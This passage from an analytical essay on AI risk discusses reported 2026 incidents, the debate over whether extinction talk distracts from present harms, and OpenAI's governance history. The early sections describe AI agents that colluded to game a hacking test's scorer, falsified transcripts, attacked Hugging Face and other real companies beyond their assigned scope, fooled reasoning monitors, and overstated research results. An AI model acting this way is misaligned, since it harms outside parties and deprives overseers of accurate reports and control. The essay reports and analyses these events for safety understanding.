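His best point is about tested circumstances. An agent that schemes to pass a test has shown that it steers toward passing tests. Concluding that it would seize a weapons laboratory extends that pattern a very long way. The same caution applies when companies say their models will behave well in untested situations.

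### The break-in at Hugging Face

The most detailed evidence comes from the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed it from over a thousand transcripts during six days at OpenAI's offices. Two of them work for the evaluator METR and the third for the nonprofit Redwood Research. OpenAI did not pay them for the assessment. It could redact confidential material, but they say they noted any important redactions.

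On July 8, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent was supposed to work alone, exploiting a particular flaw in a program and retrieving a secret string, or "flag", as proof. OpenAI had unintentionally made some of the tasks impossible. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat, discovered that others were working in parallel, and set up a shared message board. By July 13 about 1,200 agents had used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files.

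Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they wrongly reasoned that the automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject a flag obtained in an unintended way, so they set out to fool it. During its active periods, one agent sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Others recruited agents with little budget left and had them run experiments that were likely to ruin the recruits' own runs.

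The agents attacked Hugging Face because they expected to find clues about how the scorer worked. About 700 took part. Of the 533 active on the board once the attack was under way, more than 90 percent quickly joined in, although they acknowledged in their written reasoning that it was out of scope and unethical. Ajeya Cotra told Axios that the agents kept coordinating even after they had the answers (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026).

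Merchant's explanation covers part of this. OpenAI did direct the agents to hack, and it gave some of them tasks they could not complete. Both are good reasons to hold the company responsible. But nobody directed the agents to work together, attack another company or falsify their records. Seymour's claim that a model's goals could only be human purposes "reflected passively" in its design has the same difficulty. OpenAI's purpose was to measure how well the agents could hack. The agents worked to get a passing score, which the test rewarded, and defeated that purpose in the process.

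The incident also bears on instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal gives a capable planner reason to seek power and protect itself. In pursuit of a test score, the agents sought information, helpers and access to other people's computers, much as the theory predicts. But they showed little sign of protecting themselves, and some crashed their own runs to gather information for the rest. The simple version of the theory does not predict this, though a proponent can answer that these agents had little left to lose and that their sacrifice served a shared aim. The attack faded on July 12, when many runs ended, including those of all the main coordinators the investigators had identified. By then, the agents had learned little of use about the scorer.

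Wijk and colleagues found falsified commands in roughly 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated, always on a small scale. Whenever agents gave a reason for tampering, it was to deceive the scorer, not people. But anyone who relied on one of those transcripts to learn what the agent had done would also have been deceived.

### Anthropic's four incidents

At the end of July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations. In September the company added a fourth case and published a longer assessment. In every case Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. The company searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

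In July Anthropic had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that the internet they were using was simulated. In September it admitted that it had been too sure of what the models believed, since its only evidence was what they said they believed. This caution resembled Seymour's, but it led Anthropic to a more worrying conclusion.

In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then used a password or similar credential leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database. The researchers later reran the models from points partway through the incidents, changing the evidence they saw. Clearer evidence that the systems were real did not meaningfully change the model's behavior, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of the same model,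 shown the same evidence without the history of the task, were much more likely to recognize a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model had two faults, recklessness and biased reasoning, by which it meant that the model interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue.

These experiments test for a goal in the sense that matters for safety, because they show which changes alter a model's behavior. Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but treated it as part of the exercise. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead far less often. An unreleased research model stopped as soon as it identified its environment as real, but it continued in most reruns.

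Anthropic found no coordination between agents, no concealment and no aim beyond the assigned exercise. It expects similar incidents to be unlikely in ordinary use, when nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack. The company has an interest in that conclusion, but has agreed to let METR investigate. Anthropic also found that in a simulated version of the worst incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. One set of monitors, which read models' written reasoning for signs of sabotage, would have missed the original incident because the model's repeated claims that everything was simulated misled them too.

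Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that Britain's AI Security Institute also reported unauthorized actions by Mythos 5 on the live internet. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access for that test.

### Proofs, failed research and METR's verdict on the risk

Mathematics provides the clearest evidence against the view that models only rearrange what people have written, because models have produced proofs and algorithms that they could not have copied from their training data. In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described OpenAI's AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which includes a formal version for the proof checker Lean. The result implies that for many optimization problems even a slight improvement on the standard approximations is extremely hard to compute. Aaronson reported that Dana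 Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction. In *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, published the same month, Anthropic reported that an internal Claude model had found, without human input, the core of an algorithm that refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how hard certain logic problems are. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow noted in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that OpenAI's separate refutation came with a machine-checked proof.

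Proving theorems isn't dangerous in itself, though, and mathematics suits these systems unusually well because a computer can check each step. They have done worse at open-ended research. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI tested whether two models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* reported that after thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, and that both overstated their results. Two newer models that already knew of the method did better but did not fully solve the task. This is evidence against the idea that AI can already improve itself without people. It is less reassuring about security, because GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models in the ExploitGym test that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

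AI can speed up research without being able to do it alone. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought AI's help with the research probably caused most of the acceleration.

In *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July 2026. That supports skeptics who think current systems could not take over anything. But METR agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate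 for confidently ruling out misalignment". The verdict covers models as of July, and OpenAI has released more capable ones since.

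## Does talk of extinction draw attention from present harms?

AI agents that break into real companies do harm now and also suggest what more capable systems might do. But critics often treat present harms and extinction as competing for attention, as a June 2023 editorial in *Nature* did. According to *Big bang, low bar*, a published reply, the editorial concluded that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive" and called for serious discussion of actual risks.

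The claim that talk of extinction draws attention from present harms implies that those harms would get more concern, coverage, money and legislation if people talked less about extinction. Counting how often people mention extinction cannot test this, because they might otherwise have talked about something other than present harms.

### Public concern

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim on the public in three online experiments with a total of 10,800 participants. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered their hypotheses, recording them before collecting data.

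Some participants read five headlines and opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity, some read about its immediate harms, and some read about its benefits. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the tone would be the same across groups. Depending on the experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

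Reading about extinction did not consistently reduce people's concern about AI's immediate harms. It raised their rating of AI's capability to cause extinction by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. In the first experiment, it also raised their rating of AI's capability to cause immediate harms, by 0.18 points. Participants in the third experiment thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

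In the second experiment, however, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance after an adjustment for the large number of hypotheses (p = 0.051). The third experiment was larger and asked each person about several immediate harms instead of one. It found a rise of 0.11 points, which could easily be chance. The published figures imply that the true effect in that experiment could plausibly be anywhere from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4.

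The essay *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* says the study shows that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes herself was more cautious, saying in a statement from the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

Her wording is better, because a short survey experiment is weak evidence about institutions. Legislatures have limited time and foundations have fixed budgets, so they have to choose among dangers that a survey participant can rate equally high. The experiments also cannot show how a senator acts after a year of meetings with AI executives. Reading five headlines is different from following years of news coverage, and the control group had already been exposed to the publicity of 2023.

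Warnings of extinction may not have moved the public much. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that campaigns based on such warnings had not produced sustained mobilization. They tested messages on 1,063 people and report that concern rises when the subject is closer to home, such as jobs, relationships or mental health. They published ten months before Jacob Coxon's resignation post, which reached far more people than earlier warnings. But if extinction messages mobilized few people before that post, they can't have drawn many away from other campaigns.

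### Press coverage and research money

Editors have limited space, so stories about extinction can displace stories about present harms. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, analyzed 16,312 English-language articles about AI's negative impacts, published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. About half covered societal risks such as job losses and political deception, and a third covered legal problems such as discrimination and violations of privacy. Existential risks appeared in 7.24 percent. These figures are approximate, because a language model did most of the sorting and the researchers found that about 15 percent of its labels in a sample were plainly wrong.

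Environmental harm appeared in 1.86 percent of the articles, about a quarter as many as mentioned extinction. Right-leaning outlets covered extinction more than left-leaning ones did (9.1 against 6.8 percent) and the environment less (0.7 against 2.4 percent). The outlets' politics could explain this pattern just as well as extinction stories crowding out environmental ones. A better test would compare coverage of present harms just before and just after a burst of extinction news, such as the one in May 2023.

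Funders also have to choose among causes. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, report that Open Philanthropy has directed $336 million to AI safety research focused on alignment. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* cites a 2024 news report that the Future of Life Institute had received more than $600 million. These sums are large for a small field, but Open Philanthropy also funded work on global health, farm animals and pandemics. Without the extinction argument, its money would more likely have gone to those causes than to research on facial recognition.

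Public agencies provide better evidence that talk of extinction draws attention from present harms. When Britain's AI Security Institute turned toward catastrophic risks, its staff had less time for ethical concerns, though ministers' interest in national security could explain the change.

### Legislation

American states have passed far more laws about present harms than about catastrophes. They enacted 109 AI laws in the first half of 2026, according to Babwah Brennen's *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026). Fourteen dealt with companion chatbots and at least six with health insurers' use of AI. Only Illinois was close to enacting a full frontier safety law, while Connecticut had adopted only the whistleblower protections from such a law.

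Efforts to regulate present harms suffered one serious defeat. Babwah Brennen describes a "near total collapse" of broad protection against algorithmic discrimination, and Colorado greatly narrowed the law it had passed in 2024. Federal pressure is a likelier cause than preoccupation with extinction, which should have led legislators to pass more laws on frontier AI, when in fact they passed hardly any. President Trump's order of December 2025 threatened states that had "onerous" AI laws but made exceptions for child safety and data centers, and states then legislated heavily on both.

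Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, studied what state policymakers think about before they write laws by reading the reports of all 18 state AI committees that had published one. Of the reports, 61 percent mentioned discrimination or toxic content, while none mentioned the possibility of AI pursuing its own goals against human ones. That possibility appeared in 48 percent of the research papers they used for comparison.

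The committees still covered present harms in less depth than benefits. They described how AI could improve farming, for example, but mentioned no risks to agriculture. Industry was well represented, accounting for 19 of the 35 outside participants who informed New Jersey's committee. Fewer panels included labor organizations or community groups.

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) describes a similar pattern in six Senate hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024. Three ideas recurred: AI would bring tremendous benefits, nobody could stop it, and American companies had to stay ahead of China's. Sam Altman told senators that AI might one day help cure cancer, but that current systems could not. At a later hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without that qualification. He also dismissed a pause as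 unrealistic because the industry was in a "gold rush". The belief that AI was inevitable therefore worked against people who feared extinction as well as people who wanted to limit present harms.

Leach identifies themes but doesn't measure how much time each took, so the analysis can't show how much any theme displaced others. It contains a good example of criti-hype. Stuart Russell, who has warned of extinction for years, told the senators that AGI could be worth at least $14 quadrillion and called this "a huge magnet in the future pulling us forward".

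According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, Britain's House of Lords called apocalyptic fears of AI exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, although it accepted that catastrophe could not be ruled out.

At some meetings, though, extinction did come first. Senator Chuck Schumer opened one of his AI forums by asking everyone how likely they thought doom was. Loi and colleagues add that an Open Philanthropy fellowship had placed a policy adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich, one of the four senators who led the forums. This shows that people worried about extinction had access to senators, but Loi and colleagues name no bill on present harms that failed because of that access.

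### The argument in premises

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, restate the complaint as a formal argument. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 pause letter, so he has a side in the dispute. The argument goes:

1. Talk of extinction increases hype and investment in AI, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they advocate self-regulation, lets companies steer public discussion toward future risks, and leads politicians to focus legislation on future AI.
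2. If talk of extinction has these effects, it distracts from addressing the harms AI causes today.
3. Therefore, talk of extinction distracts from addressing the harms AI causes today.

Swoboda and colleagues agree that investment rose, with funding for generative AI growing almost eightfold in 2023 to $25.2 billion. But they think the release of ChatGPT explains this more simply, because it attracted investors and alarmed researchers. The timing supports their explanation, since ChatGPT came out six months before the heads of the AI companies signed the extinction statement.

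They make a similar point about executives, who have long dominated policy debates in other industries. Tobacco and energy companies did so while playing down the dangers of their products. So executives can gain influence without talking about extinction, but such talk may still give AI executives more influence, as it probably did at Schumer's forum.

Their reply about steering public discussion is weaker. They cite Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who called biased and historically inaccurate images from its Gemini model "unacceptable" after the company had taken the feature offline. But a company has to respond to a scandal even if it usually prefers to talk about other things.

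They point out that Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes in 2024 but vetoed SB 1047, the frontier safety bill. That example is weaker now, because in 2025 he signed SB 53, another frontier safety bill, and vetoed SB 7, which would have regulated employers' use of automated decision systems. But the number of employers SB 7 would have affected probably explains that veto better than distraction does.

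Swoboda and colleagues also reject the second premise, because attention to one danger need not reduce attention to another. California's labor federation, for instance, supported both SB 53 and SB 7. Swoboda and colleagues concede that some measures do compete. Cleaning bias out of training data might do nothing to prevent loss of control, so a laboratory would have to decide how much effort to give each problem. Their conclusion that the distraction argument is "largely unsupported" is fair for the general claim, but it does not rule out a narrower version, in which extinction takes up time at a particular meeting or agency that would otherwise have gone to present harms.

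### Moral panic and the ranking of dangers

Luccioni and LaCroix describe another way that talk of extinction might distract from present harms. They start from the sociologist Stanley Cohen's account of moral panics. In a typical case, the press exaggerates a minor incident, public figures condemn whoever they hold responsible, and governments introduce controls that outlast the fear. The targets, whom Cohen called "folk devils", usually belong to a marginalized group. Luccioni and LaCroix think AI has inverted this pattern, because the industry's own leaders spread the alarm, and the folk devil is an imagined, all-powerful version of their product. They think this makes conflicts over energy, labor and data look like engineering problems that only insiders can solve.

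This fits Schumer's forum quite well. But Luccioni and LaCroix define a moral panic as outrage that far exceeds the objective harm, so using the term assumes that the danger is small, which is what the two sides disagree about. They also argue that talk of "rogue" agents made OpenAI's security failure in the Hugging Face attack look like an unpredictable quirk. Bernie Sanders used the same attack to argue for a law that could send developers to prison, so the story does not reliably protect the company.

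Their paper also contains evidence against the claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. It lists temporary halts to data center construction in New York State, in Hamilton, Ontario, and in Thailand. San Francisco passed its own moratorium in October 2026, a month after Coxon's post. Opposition to a present harm was therefore growing while extinction was in the news.

AlgorithmWatch makes a more careful argument. Loi and colleagues take long-term risks seriously and accept that work on present and future dangers could complement each other. They think the two conflict when longtermists rank dangers by expected value. This objection does not apply to people who fear for those already alive.

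They also suspect that such calculations favor dangers with short, easily modeled chains of causes. They describe a longer chain in which human rights violations erode democracy, governments stop cooperating, and nobody can deal with a threat to civilization. If this chain is plausible, people who want to prevent extinction have their own reason to protect rights now.

### What the companies do

Loi and colleagues say that extinction talk suits AI companies because it does not threaten their near-term profits. They reason that the profits will continue if AI stays under control and will no longer matter if it doesn't. This view was reasonable in September 2025, but a year later fear of extinction had led to the Sanders-Casar bill, which would ban the companies' main project.

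The companies have responded differently to milder bills. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed the 2023 statement, but OpenAI and Google opposed SB 1047 the following year. OpenAI argued that such rules should come from the federal government. Anthropic asked for amendments, and after legislators made some of them, Dario Amodei wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025.

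According to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), OpenAI had opposed similar bills but later endorsed the one in Illinois, which requires outside audits from 2028. OpenAI called this a kind of reverse federalism, in which a few large states set a standard that the rest of the market follows.

Political spending also divides the industry. In August 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz helped launch Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million to support candidates who favor light regulation. It soon targeted Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act. Brockman was spending his own money, but his donation does not look like an attempt to slow down a technology that might kill everyone. Anthropic gave $20 million in early 2026 to Public First Action, which backs candidates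 who want stronger safeguards.

Securities law requires warnings to investors, such as the one in Anthropic's prospectus, so they are weaker evidence. There is no good evidence that extinction talk has increased any company's revenue. Nvidia's chief scientist, William Dally, told senators that AI had benefits and that trying to contain it was futile, and Nvidia became one of the world's most valuable companies without warning of extinction.

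### Three explanations for the warnings

Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas note in *Views on AI aren't binary* (2024) that talk of extinction also helps companies recruit. Such benefits don't show why executives give the warnings, and three explanations lead to different predictions about what companies will do.

If the warnings are marketing, companies should issue them when selling their products and welcome employees who repeat them. The evidence fits neither prediction well. Michael Serazio found that AI companies' television commercials are reassuring. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2024 complaint to American securities regulators in which OpenAI whistleblowers alleged that the company used restrictive agreements to stop employees from reporting safety risks. A company that profited from alarm would have little reason to do this. If the warnings are marketing, executives should also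 avoid the subject when it might lead to regulation. Altman did not mention extinction when senators asked about his worst fears in May 2023, but he signed the extinction statement two weeks later.

Company leaders may instead believe the warnings but feel unable to stop because of competition. If so, they would probably have expressed their fears before they had anything to sell, and would now support rules that also bind their rivals. Amodei was discussing the danger in 2013, and both he and Demis Hassabis have said they would slow down if others did. Anthropic's support for SB 53 also fits this explanation. OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 does not, because that bill would have applied to its main American competitors too. An executive who believed the warnings might have opposed the bill because it would not have applied to Chinese laboratories, but OpenAI endorsed an Illinois bill that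 would not apply to them either.

The third explanation is regulatory capture, a bid to keep newcomers out. Luccioni and LaCroix warn that licenses, thresholds based on computing power and expensive compliance procedures could have this effect. If this explanation is right, large companies would ask for rules that small ones can't afford. Yet SB 1047 and most of SB 53 were aimed at the largest developers, which would bear most of the cost. Altman also told senators that new laws should not stop innovation by smaller companies and open-source developers. Leach regards his statement as a familiar use of small business to defend large companies. That may be right, but Altman was not asking for rules that burden competitors. Most of the companies also weren't eager to attend the New York City Council's hearing.

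A weaker version of the capture hypothesis has held up better. It predicts that companies will accept mild rules, preferably the same ones everywhere, to avoid strict ones. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, which could have blocked the release of a model, and later endorsed the Illinois bill, which relies on disclosure and audits. Companies in many industries behave this way, including ones that have never claimed their products could cause human extinction.

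## OpenAI's board crisis and its conversion from nonprofit control

OpenAI had adopted strict rules for itself before it opposed strict laws. A nonprofit board controlled the company, could dismiss its chief executive, and had a duty to put humanity's interests ahead of investors' returns. OpenAI therefore seemed more likely than other AI companies to restrain itself. In November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive but had to reinstate him within five days. Two years later, OpenAI replaced the structure with one that investors preferred.

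### The capped return

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. According to KPBS (2025), it pledged that its assets were "irrevocably dedicated" to making AI that benefits humanity. Within two years its founders decided they couldn't compete without outside money, and in March 2019 they created a subsidiary they called a "capped-profit" company. In the announcement, OpenAI (2019) said it would need to invest billions of dollars in computing and staff.

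The cap limited how much each investor could take out. For first-round investors, the limit was 100 times their investment:

investor's return = the smaller of R and 100 × I

Here I is the investment and R is everything the stake earns. Anything above the cap goes to the nonprofit. In TechCrunch's example, an investor who puts in $10 million reaches the cap at $1 billion. If the stake earns $3 billion, the investor keeps $1 billion and the nonprofit gets $2 billion. The nonprofit therefore gets nothing from such an investment unless it grows more than a hundredfold, and some people doubted at the time that the cap would make OpenAI any different from other startups. OpenAI expected to set lower caps for later investors but did not publish them. In 2023 *The Economist* reported a rule change that would raise the cap by 20 percent a year from 2025, enough to double it in about four years.

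The rules on control were stricter. Only a minority of directors could own stakes in the company, and only directors without stakes could vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Investors and employees signed agreements that OpenAI's charter came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". OpenAI also promised in the charter to stop competing with any careful, well-intentioned rival that came close to building AGI first, and to help it instead.

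### Five days in November

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, used this structure to reassure the public. "The board can fire me, I think that's important," he said in June 2023 (Guest and Meaker, 2023, *Sam Altman's Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse*). Three directors had left that year without being replaced, which reduced the board to six members: Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three people from outside the company, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. Sutskever and the three outsiders together had a majority.

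On Friday, November 17, the four directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They gave no examples. Brockman resigned the same day. Microsoft, which had committed $13 billion, learned of the decision just before the public did and could not vote to reverse it. An academic at New York University told Fortune (2023) that investors who supply so much capital usually have some say in how a company uses it.

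Microsoft and other investors had other ways to influence the board. Over the weekend, several investment firms pressed it to take Altman back. On Sunday the board instead appointed Emmett Shear, former head of the streaming site Twitch. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, then hired Altman and Brockman and offered jobs to OpenAI's staff. On Monday, 745 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed it too, and apologized for his part in the dismissal.

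The directors still had legal control, but the company was about to lose nearly all its employees. By Wednesday Altman was chief executive again. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats, and Bret Taylor joined the board as chair, along with the economist Lawrence Summers. "It turns out that they couldn't fire him, and that was bad," the philosopher Toby Ord told Guest and Meaker.

### Workers or shareholders

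A socialist could read the employees' letter as the act of shareholders rather than workers, because the dismissal put a planned sale of their shares at risk. Just before the crisis, the investment firm Thrive Capital was arranging to buy shares from employees at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Defector reports that investors had valued it at $27 to $29 billion in April, so employees stood to sell for about three times the April price.

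The money must have mattered, but it doesn't explain every signature. The board had given employees no reason to accept its decision, and even those without shares might have wanted the company to survive. Toner later said that many employees feared retaliation if they did not support Altman. The letter is therefore weak evidence of what any one employee wanted, since 97 percent of the staff signed it under such pressure.

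The effect of shares on employees' conduct became clearer in May 2024, when it emerged that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticize it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. In April 2025, twelve former employees asked a court to let them argue against the company's plan to end nonprofit control. People with the same training, and often the same fears, as current employees were more willing to oppose the company once they had left.

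The letter was also effective collective action. Employees jointly threatened to quit, and the board gave way in two days. This should trouble anyone who expects organized workers to slow AI down, because these workers used their power to restore the executive the safety-minded directors had removed. A union might have made different demands, but OpenAI has no recognized union, and one whose members held millions of dollars in shares could have demanded the same thing.

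### Why the board acted

The Nation's *How Sam Altman Ran Afoul of the Keepers of the AI Faith*, published before Altman's return, described his dismissal as a religious schism between people who wanted to build AGI quickly and more cautious believers. Other accounts, such as Scientific American's *OpenAI's Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity*, soon presented it as a conflict between safety and profit, in which the directors had tried to stop something dangerous and Microsoft's money had stopped them.

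Later disclosures suggest that the directors' main complaint was that Altman, the chief executive, had misled them. In May 2024 Toner said that he had withheld information about the release of ChatGPT and his ownership of OpenAI's startup fund, and had given the board inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes. In April 2026 *The New Yorker* reported that Sutskever and others had compiled about 70 pages of internal messages and documents for the board, and had accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying, particularly about safety.

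Some evidence supports Altman. Shear, who had no obvious reason to protect him, denied that the board had removed him over a disagreement about safety. Lawyers who investigated for the new board concluded in March 2024 that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". But OpenAI released no written report of their findings, so outsiders cannot tell how the lawyers weighed the directors' complaints.

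These accounts weaken the claim that the board was trying to stop a particular dangerous system. The dispute still bears on safety, because a board that doesn't know what its company is releasing can't decide whether the release is safe. According to Slashdot's *What Exactly Happened At OpenAI?*, Sutskever defended the dismissal at a staff meeting as "the board doing its duty to the mission of the nonprofit".

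The claim that capital defeated OpenAI's charter describes how the crisis ended better than how it began. The directors contributed to their own defeat by not preparing the staff or Microsoft, and by refusing to explain themselves even when their own interim chief executive turned against them. They might have won if they had made a public case and chosen a successor whom employees trusted. But they would still have needed someone to pay for the computing power OpenAI needed next, and the people able to pay wanted Altman to run the company.

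### Whether the mission was a cover

Some critics go further and say the safety mission was a cover from the start. The journalist Karen Hao gives a more careful account in *Empire of AI* (2025), for which she interviewed about 300 people. She compares AI companies to colonial empires, which took land and labor and justified this as bringing progress to everyone. She says AI companies take people's writing and art, rely on badly paid workers in countries such as Kenya, and promise that AGI will benefit humanity. She argues that this promise helped OpenAI attract talent and money, and was vague enough for the company's leaders to reinterpret whenever their plans changed.

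Documents from the founders support part of this. In a 2016 email, Sutskever told Elon Musk, who was then funding OpenAI, that sharing research helped with recruitment but that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building advanced AI. In private notes from 2017, later disclosed in a lawsuit, Brockman wrote that it would be a lie to say they were committed to the nonprofit and then turn OpenAI into a for-profit three months later. The founders evidently considered both openness and the nonprofit form negotiable early on.

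Neither document shows that the founders were pretending to fear AI. If they had wanted only a cover, they would have been foolish to give outsiders enough votes to dismiss the chief executive. Hao's argument, like Seymour's about extinction talk, doesn't require anyone to have been insincere.

A scholar of nonprofits at The Fletcher School has cited OpenAI's removal of the word "safely" from its mission statement as another sign of change. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because OpenAI's 2019 announcement had already defined its mission as ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity" and mentioned safety only in describing how it would do so.

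### From separation to settlement

After the failed dismissal, investors began demanding that OpenAI give up its nonprofit status, according to *Inside OpenAI's Controversial Plan to Abandon its Nonprofit Roots*, published in Garrison Lovely's newsletter, Obsolete. In September 2024, Reuters reported a plan to end the nonprofit's control, remove the cap and give Altman shares. OpenAI confirmed most of this in December. An ordinary public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose, would run the business, and the nonprofit would fund charitable work in health, education and science.

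Investors made their funding conditional on their demands. SiliconANGLE's *Newly completed OpenAI restructuring gives Microsoft $135B stake* (2025) reports that SoftBank, for example, made $22.5 billion of its investment depend on the restructuring. This is the best evidence that investors' interests prevailed over the charter. OpenAI had told its first investors to accept that they might lose everything for the sake of the mission, but five years later its investors could require it to restructure to get their money.

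OpenAI also needed two state attorneys general not to object to its conversion. Kathy Jennings of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, represents the beneficiaries of Delaware charities, and OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity". Rob Bonta of California supervises charitable assets in his state, and asked OpenAI how it planned to transfer them, according to The Markup's *California Is Investigating OpenAI's Conversion To a For-Profit Company* (2025).

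Two campaigns pressed the attorneys general of California and Delaware to intervene. On April 9, 2025, nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations petitioned California's Rob Bonta to protect the charity's assets. They objected that private interests, Microsoft above all, would profit from something OpenAI had promised to the public. OpenAI accused the petitioners of "serious misconceptions" in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025). Also in April, former OpenAI employees and AI safety advocates published an open letter under the name Not For Private Gain. This second group cared most about who would control AGI, while the petitioners cared more about public wealth, but both wanted the attorneys general to stop the transaction. On May 5 OpenAI abandoned its plan to separate the company from the nonprofit, and in October the attorneys general accepted a revised plan.

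The table condenses a comparison from Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025).

| | 2019 to 2025 | Plan of December 2024 | Settlement of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control | Runs the company through its board | None beyond a minority shareholder's | Appoints the company's directors and can remove them |
| Mission or profit | Mission first | Directors balance the two | Mission only, in safety and security decisions |
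| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2 percent, plus returns above the caps | Reportedly $30 billion | 26 percent, worth $130 billion, plus a warrant |
| AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit to govern | No provision | No separate right to govern it |

Microsoft received about 27 percent, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47 percent. Jennings and Bonta also insisted that a safety committee of the nonprofit, now named the OpenAI Foundation, be able to halt a model's release even if the model met the company's own safety thresholds. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists this power among Jennings's conditions. The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board.

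Investors won the right to unlimited returns and the freedom to sell AGI, but they did not get everything in the December plan. Public officials, backed by campaigners, preserved some of the control that the company had been about to give up.

### How strong is the remaining control?

Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. This overlooks the nonprofit's attempt to do so in November 2023, though the failure of that attempt better supports his conclusion.

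The overlap between the two boards is another concern. When the settlement took effect, every director of the foundation except Zico Kolter, the safety committee's chair, was also a director of the company. OpenAI has to appoint a second director who sits only on the foundation's board within a year. Not For Private Gain warns that if the shared directors are loyal mainly to the company, the foundation's power to appoint and remove directors will be meaningless, because they would be supervising themselves.

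The foundation's control also depends on a special class of shares, which its board may give up. In the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI promised to give the attorney general at least 21 days' notice before agreeing to reduce the rights attached to those shares. The notice allows time for a lawsuit but doesn't give the state an automatic veto.

Shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any year. If votes are proportional to shares, removing a director against the foundation's wishes when it holds 26 percent would take about 90 percent of the other shareholders' votes. New share issues make this easier by diluting the foundation's stake, which had fallen to about 22.5 percent by late 2026. At that level, opponents would need 86 percent of the remaining votes. The foundation could still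 choose the replacements.

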